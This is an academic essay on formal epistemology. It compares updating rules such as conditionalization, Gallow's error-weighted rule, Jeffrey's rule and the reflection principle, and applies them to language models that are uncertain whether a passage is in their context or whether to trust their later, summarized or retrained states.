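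These results assume that the agent carries out her plan perfectly. The rule requires the observer of the unmarked clock to become certain of the hand's exact position, but Isaacs and Russell point out that she can't reliably follow it. If she tries, she will often become certain of a neighbouring position.

Gallow adds that the rule does not help an externalist who takes evidence to be whatever it is rational to be certain of. The rule makes it rational to be certain what one's total evidence is, which makes evidence of that kind transparent.

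### Planning for mistakes

Gallow's own rule allows for an agent who responds to the wrong evidence. Let T(f) be the proposition that f is what experience has taught her, and U(e) the proposition that she responds in the way she planned for e. Her planned credence in p for e should be

C(p | T(f)) × C(T(f) | U(e)), summed over every f that experience might teach.

She considers each lesson that could have led to this response and weights it by its probability given the response. In his parable of the shaking hands, suppose she presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbouring button 10% of the time. Pressing button 2 should lead her to give credence 0.8 to the screen showing 2 and 0.1 to each of 1 and 3. It should also leave her unsure which button she pressed, with credence 0.66 in button 2, 0.16 in each neighbour and 0.02 in button 4. If she is certain never to make mistakes,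 the rule reduces to auto-epistemic conditionalization.

The rule always satisfies reflection. Her expected future credence in p is the sum, over all e, of her planned credence given e times C(U(e)). For each f, the products C(T(f) | U(e)) × C(U(e)) add up to C(T(f)), so her expected credence equals the sum of C(p | T(f)) × C(T(f)) over all f, which is C(p). Her inquiries therefore can't be biased, even if the bodies of evidence overlap.

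In simple cases, Isaacs and Russell reach the same credences from their guess models. But they also consider an agent who ends up with credences that she didn't plan for any situation. A musician's sibling knows that applicants who win a certain competition have a 90% chance of admission to a conservatory, but is too emotionally involved to sustain any credence in admission except 0, 0.5 or 1. If the musician wins, which of these credences is best depends on how we measure accuracy. A credence of 1 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. But the logarithmic penalty for certainty in a falsehood is infinite, so by that measure 0.5 is better. The same would apply to a network that could express only a few levels of confidence.

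Gallow says he has no advice for agents like this. Schwarz would separate the question of which available credence is best from the question of which credence is right. If the evidence supports 0.9 and the agent cannot adopt that credence, all the available ones are wrong. Having an imperfect sensor, however, is not irrational. The distinction between limited credences and limited sensors seems useful for networks too, because training a model to express finer degrees of confidence is a different task from giving it better information.

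### Why conditionalizing works for the clock

Ordinary conditionalization is still the best plan in Isaacs and Russell's version of the unmarked clock. The dial has twelve positions with equal prior probability, and the observer is equally likely to guess the true position or either of its neighbours. A guess of 3 is equally likely to come from 2, 3 or 4, so each should get a credence of 1/3, which is what conditionalizing on {2, 3, 4} gives. Schwarz finds it surprising that Isaacs and Russell recommend conditionalizing, because the plan they prove to be optimal looks more like Gallow's rule. With equal priors and equal error rates, conditionalizing and the optimal plan give the same credences about the hand's position.

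They differ if the observer's eyesight improves. The table gives the expected Brier penalty, summed over the twelve positions, for the original error rates and for an observer who guesses correctly 80% of the time.

| Plan | All three guesses equally likely | Correct guess 80%, each neighbour 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the error rates (best plan) | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Conditionalize on the three positions | 0.67 | 0.67 |
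| Auto-epistemic conditionalization | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Never update | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With the original error rates, an observer who plans to conditionalize auto-epistemically does worse than one who never looks at the clock. With the better eyesight, the same plan does better than ordinary conditionalization. Neither plan is best in general, because neither takes the error rates into account.

The guess model also removes the bias from Salow's clock trick, in which a friend sets the hand to 3 if the observer is popular and to 2 or 4 if she is not. Salow assumes that her credences always follow the three positions centred on the true one. But if she can misread the hand by one position, she will sometimes guess 1 or 5, and then she should be certain that she is unpopular. Suppose her initial credence in being popular is 1/2 and the three possible guesses for each hand position are equally likely.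 She guesses 2 or 4 with probability 1/2 and raises her credence to 2/3, guesses 3 with probability 1/3 and keeps it at 1/2, and guesses 1 or 5 with probability 1/6 and lowers it to 0. Her average credence after guessing is 1/2, the same as her initial credence. She still conditionalizes on overlapping sets, but each is centred on her guess instead of the hand.

### A passage that may not be there

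The clock's errors are symmetrical, but a language model's errors about its context may not be. In Isaacs and Russell's example, a woman always recognizes an old friend but sometimes mistakes a stranger for that friend. Similarly, suppose a passage is present in a model's context with probability 1/2. The model always outputs "found" when the passage is present, but when it is absent, the model outputs "found" half the time and "not found" the other half.

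| Situation and report | Probability |
|---|---|
| Present, "found" | 1/2 |
| Absent, "found" | 1/4 |
| Absent, "not found" | 1/4 |

The passage is present in two thirds of the cases in which the model reports "found" and in none of those in which it reports "not found". The best plan is therefore to give its presence a credence of 2/3 after "found" and 0 after "not found". The expected Brier penalty is

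1/2 × (1/3)² + 1/4 × (2/3)² + 1/4 × 0² = 1/6.

An externalist might instead treat the case like the red wall, so that the evidence establishes that the passage is present when it is, but leaves both possibilities open when it is absent. A model that conditionalizes on this evidence becomes certain if the passage is present and stays at 1/2 if it is absent. If the model could follow that plan perfectly, its expected penalty would be 0.125, but it responds as if the passage were present in half of the cases where the passage is absent.

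| Plan | Credence after "found" | Credence after "not found" | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the error rates (best plan) | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Never update | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Auto-epistemic conditionalization | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Conditionalize on the externalist's evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.3125 |

The externalist's plan does worse than never updating. It makes the agent overconfident after "found" and doesn't use the fact that "not found" is always correct. Isaacs and Russell's best plan rules out the good case after "not found" and rules out nothing after "found". They note that this reverses the expected asymmetry, in which the agent can rule something out in the good case but not in the bad one.

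Schwarz points out that a more thorough externalist could reject the comparison. On Williamson's view, a woman who recognizes her friend knows who it is and can rationally be sure, even if the same disposition would mislead her if a stranger came in. Isaacs and Russell instead weigh good and bad cases by their prior probability. Their comparison seems right for someone designing a system, because the designer has to choose one disposition for both cases before knowing which will occur.

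### Updating without certain evidence

After "found", the model's credence changes but it rules nothing out. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for changes of this kind. Suppose experience changes the agent's credences in the cells of a partition e₁ to eₙ to the new values α₁ to αₙ. Her new credence in p should be

C(p | e₁)α₁ + … + C(p | eₙ)αₙ.

Jeffrey took the new credences as given by experience, and Gallow shows how they could come from error rates. In his version of one of Jeffrey's examples, someone looks in dim light at a cloth that is equally likely to be blue, violet or green. She responds as if it were blue 70% of the time when it is blue, 20% when it is violet and 10% when it is green. After she responds as if it were blue, her credences in the three colours are those same percentages. Gallow's rule and Jeffrey's agree if experience teaches the true cell of a partition but the agent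 may misread it.

Schwarz has a related proposal for an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor. He adds "imaginary" propositions to her credence function and links them to the sensor's states, so that each state makes her certain of one of them. That certainty then changes her credences about the temperature. As Isaacs and Russell describe the proposal, an imaginary proposition need not represent any fact about her surroundings or her mind. The proposal therefore fits a network whose activations fix its credences about a museum, even though it has no credences about its activations.

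A system doesn't need uncertain evidence to handle errors that occur before the text reaches the context window. It can be certain of the message it receives and uncertain only about what the message indicates. This doesn't work for noise between the text and the answer, such as batch-dependent rounding, because the system's credences may then not follow the message exactly.

An agent who is uncertain of her evidence can still delude herself. Suppose the friend's report raises her credence that the named box is empty from 2/3 to 0.9 rather than to 1. Jeffrey's rule then raises her credence in box 1 from 1/3 to 0.45, whichever box the friend names. Gallow shows that a bookmaker can exploit this in the same way as before. The new credences must reflect how the report came about, as they do in Gallow's own rule.

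### Which plans does an agent have to carry out?

In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) defends ordinary conditionalization even for overlapping evidence. The standard arguments show at most that a plan was best before the evidence arrived. To conclude that the agent should follow it afterwards, we also need a principle about when she has to carry out her plans.

Zendejas Medina finds an unstated principle in the arguments for auto-epistemic conditionalization. It requires an agent who learns E to carry out her best plan for *learning* E. Zendejas Medina would require her to carry out only her best plan for E *being true*, because she may have learned E without learning that she learned it. Similarly, a poker player who plans to raise if she has the best hand isn't required to raise when she has it but can't tell.

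The plan with the highest expected accuracy for the case where E is true is to adopt one's earlier credences conditional on E. Other possible evidence doesn't matter, because the argument compares only plans for that case. So if an agent's evidence leaves open whether a passage is present, she should keep her credence of 1/2 that it is. She need not become certain that it is absent merely because she would have had better evidence if it were present.

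Zendejas Medina regards Gallow's rule as a standard for less ideal agents, since it takes their mistakes into account. Under Gallow's rule, an agent who is certain to carry out her plans can never be uncertain of her evidence. Zendejas Medina thinks such an agent can be uncertain of it, because even an ideal agent's evidence may not settle what her evidence is.

This is a good account of what an agent can hold herself to, but it helps a designer less. A network doesn't need to learn that a condition holds to respond to it. Gallow makes the same point about people, who might be disposed to get a headache after eating MSG even if they can't tell whether they have eaten any. If a designer can reliably make a network respond differently to two bodies of evidence, she can use the difference between them whether or not the network represents it. And someone who takes the content of the friend's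 report as her evidence and follows Zendejas Medina's rule still raises her credence in box 1 every time.

### How the choice of evidence changes the verdict

Suppose a model with the error rates above has credence 2/3 that the passage is present after it reports "found". Whether this credence is right depends on what we count as the model's evidence.

If the evidence is the text in the context window, it settles whether the passage is there. Conditionalizing on it would make the model certain either way, so a credence of 2/3 is too low even when the passage is present. The same is probably true if the evidence is the activations as a whole, because they almost certainly differ between contexts with and without the passage. But the model can't reliably conditionalize in this way, and trying to do so has an expected penalty of 0.25.

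If the evidence is instead the internal state that produces the report, 2/3 is the right credence after "found", because that state is compatible with the passage being present and with it being absent but wrongly reported. Conditionalizing on the state gives this credence, and gives 0 after "not found". The auto-epistemic rule gives the same results because the evidence is transparent. The same model could therefore violate conditionalization on the text while satisfying conditionalization on its own state.

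The weights also affect the verdict because they determine which prior and error rate the model uses. Suppose passages were absent in only 10% of the training examples, and training gave the model credences suited to that rate. After "found", its credence that the passage is present would be about 0.95. In use, where half the passages are absent, its expected penalty would be about 0.23 instead of 0.17. If we treat the weights as a prior, the model updates correctly from a bad starting point. If we count the training examples as evidence, its credence may have been a reasonable response to them. A different updating rule would not fix the problem in either case, but better training data could.

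### Trusting a later self

A system that searches for documents, summarizes its conversation or undergoes further training will act on credences it doesn't have yet. The Reflection principle seems to provide a test of whether it should now trust those later credences.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, show that an agent can trust her later self and still violate reflection. In their example, an agent will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but will stay at 1/2 if it lands tails, without realizing that she is unsure. Her current credence in heads is 1/2 but her expected future credence is 3/4, so she violates reflection. Yet by her current credences, she expects to do at least as well on any decision if she leaves it to her later self, who will either have the same credences or be certain of the truth. She could satisfy reflection by ignoring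 the coin and always staying at 1/2, but she would then be less informed.

A bookmaker who has to fix all the bets in advance can't exploit her, but one who can react to what she does needs only a small test bet. She would pay $0.99 for a $1 ticket on heads only if she were certain of heads, so if she refuses, the bookmaker learns that the coin landed tails. But she can draw the same conclusion from her refusal, and once she does, she no longer violates reflection. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such violations can last only if the link between an agent's credences and actions is too unreliable for her to work out her credences from what she does.

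Language models may be unable to tell what their evidence is, because a single randomly sampled "yes" doesn't show whether the model gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Zollman and Dorst discuss a similar theory of human judgement, that people act on a few samples drawn according to their credences.

In the found-passage example, the earlier state should trust a later state that uses the error rates. Suppose an action gains $3 if the passage is present and loses $2 if it is absent. Acting now has an expected value of $0.50. Waiting for the report and acting only after "found" raises this to $1. But the earlier state should not trust a later state that becomes certain after every "found". If the action instead gains $1 when the passage is present and loses $5 when it is absent, the earlier state would decline, but the certain state would accept after "found". Leaving the decision to the certain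 state would lose $0.75 on average.

Reflection also doesn't apply when a system expects to lose information. Gallow restricts the principle to cases in which the agent loses no evidence. Suppose a model has read clause 14 and is nearly certain what it says, but knows that a summary will soon replace the contract and leave the model with a credence of 0.7. This expected drop gives the model no reason to lower its credence now. It would do better to settle any question about the clause before the software deletes the text.

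Further training is a harder case because it can change how the model responds to evidence as well as what it believes. The model's later credences may then be untrustworthy even if their average satisfies reflection. For the one-weight model that trains on its own simulated coin tosses, the present credence in heads and the expected future credence are both 0.7, yet the model drifts to near-certainty without any evidence. Van Fraassen's original principle, as Gallow states it, is stricter. It requires that an agent's present credence, conditional on her later credence being x, also be x. The best plan in the found-passage example meets this condition, since the passage is present in exactly two thirds of the cases where the later credence is 2/3. The one-weight model fails it, because learning that it will later be almost certain of heads gives it no reason to move from 0.7.
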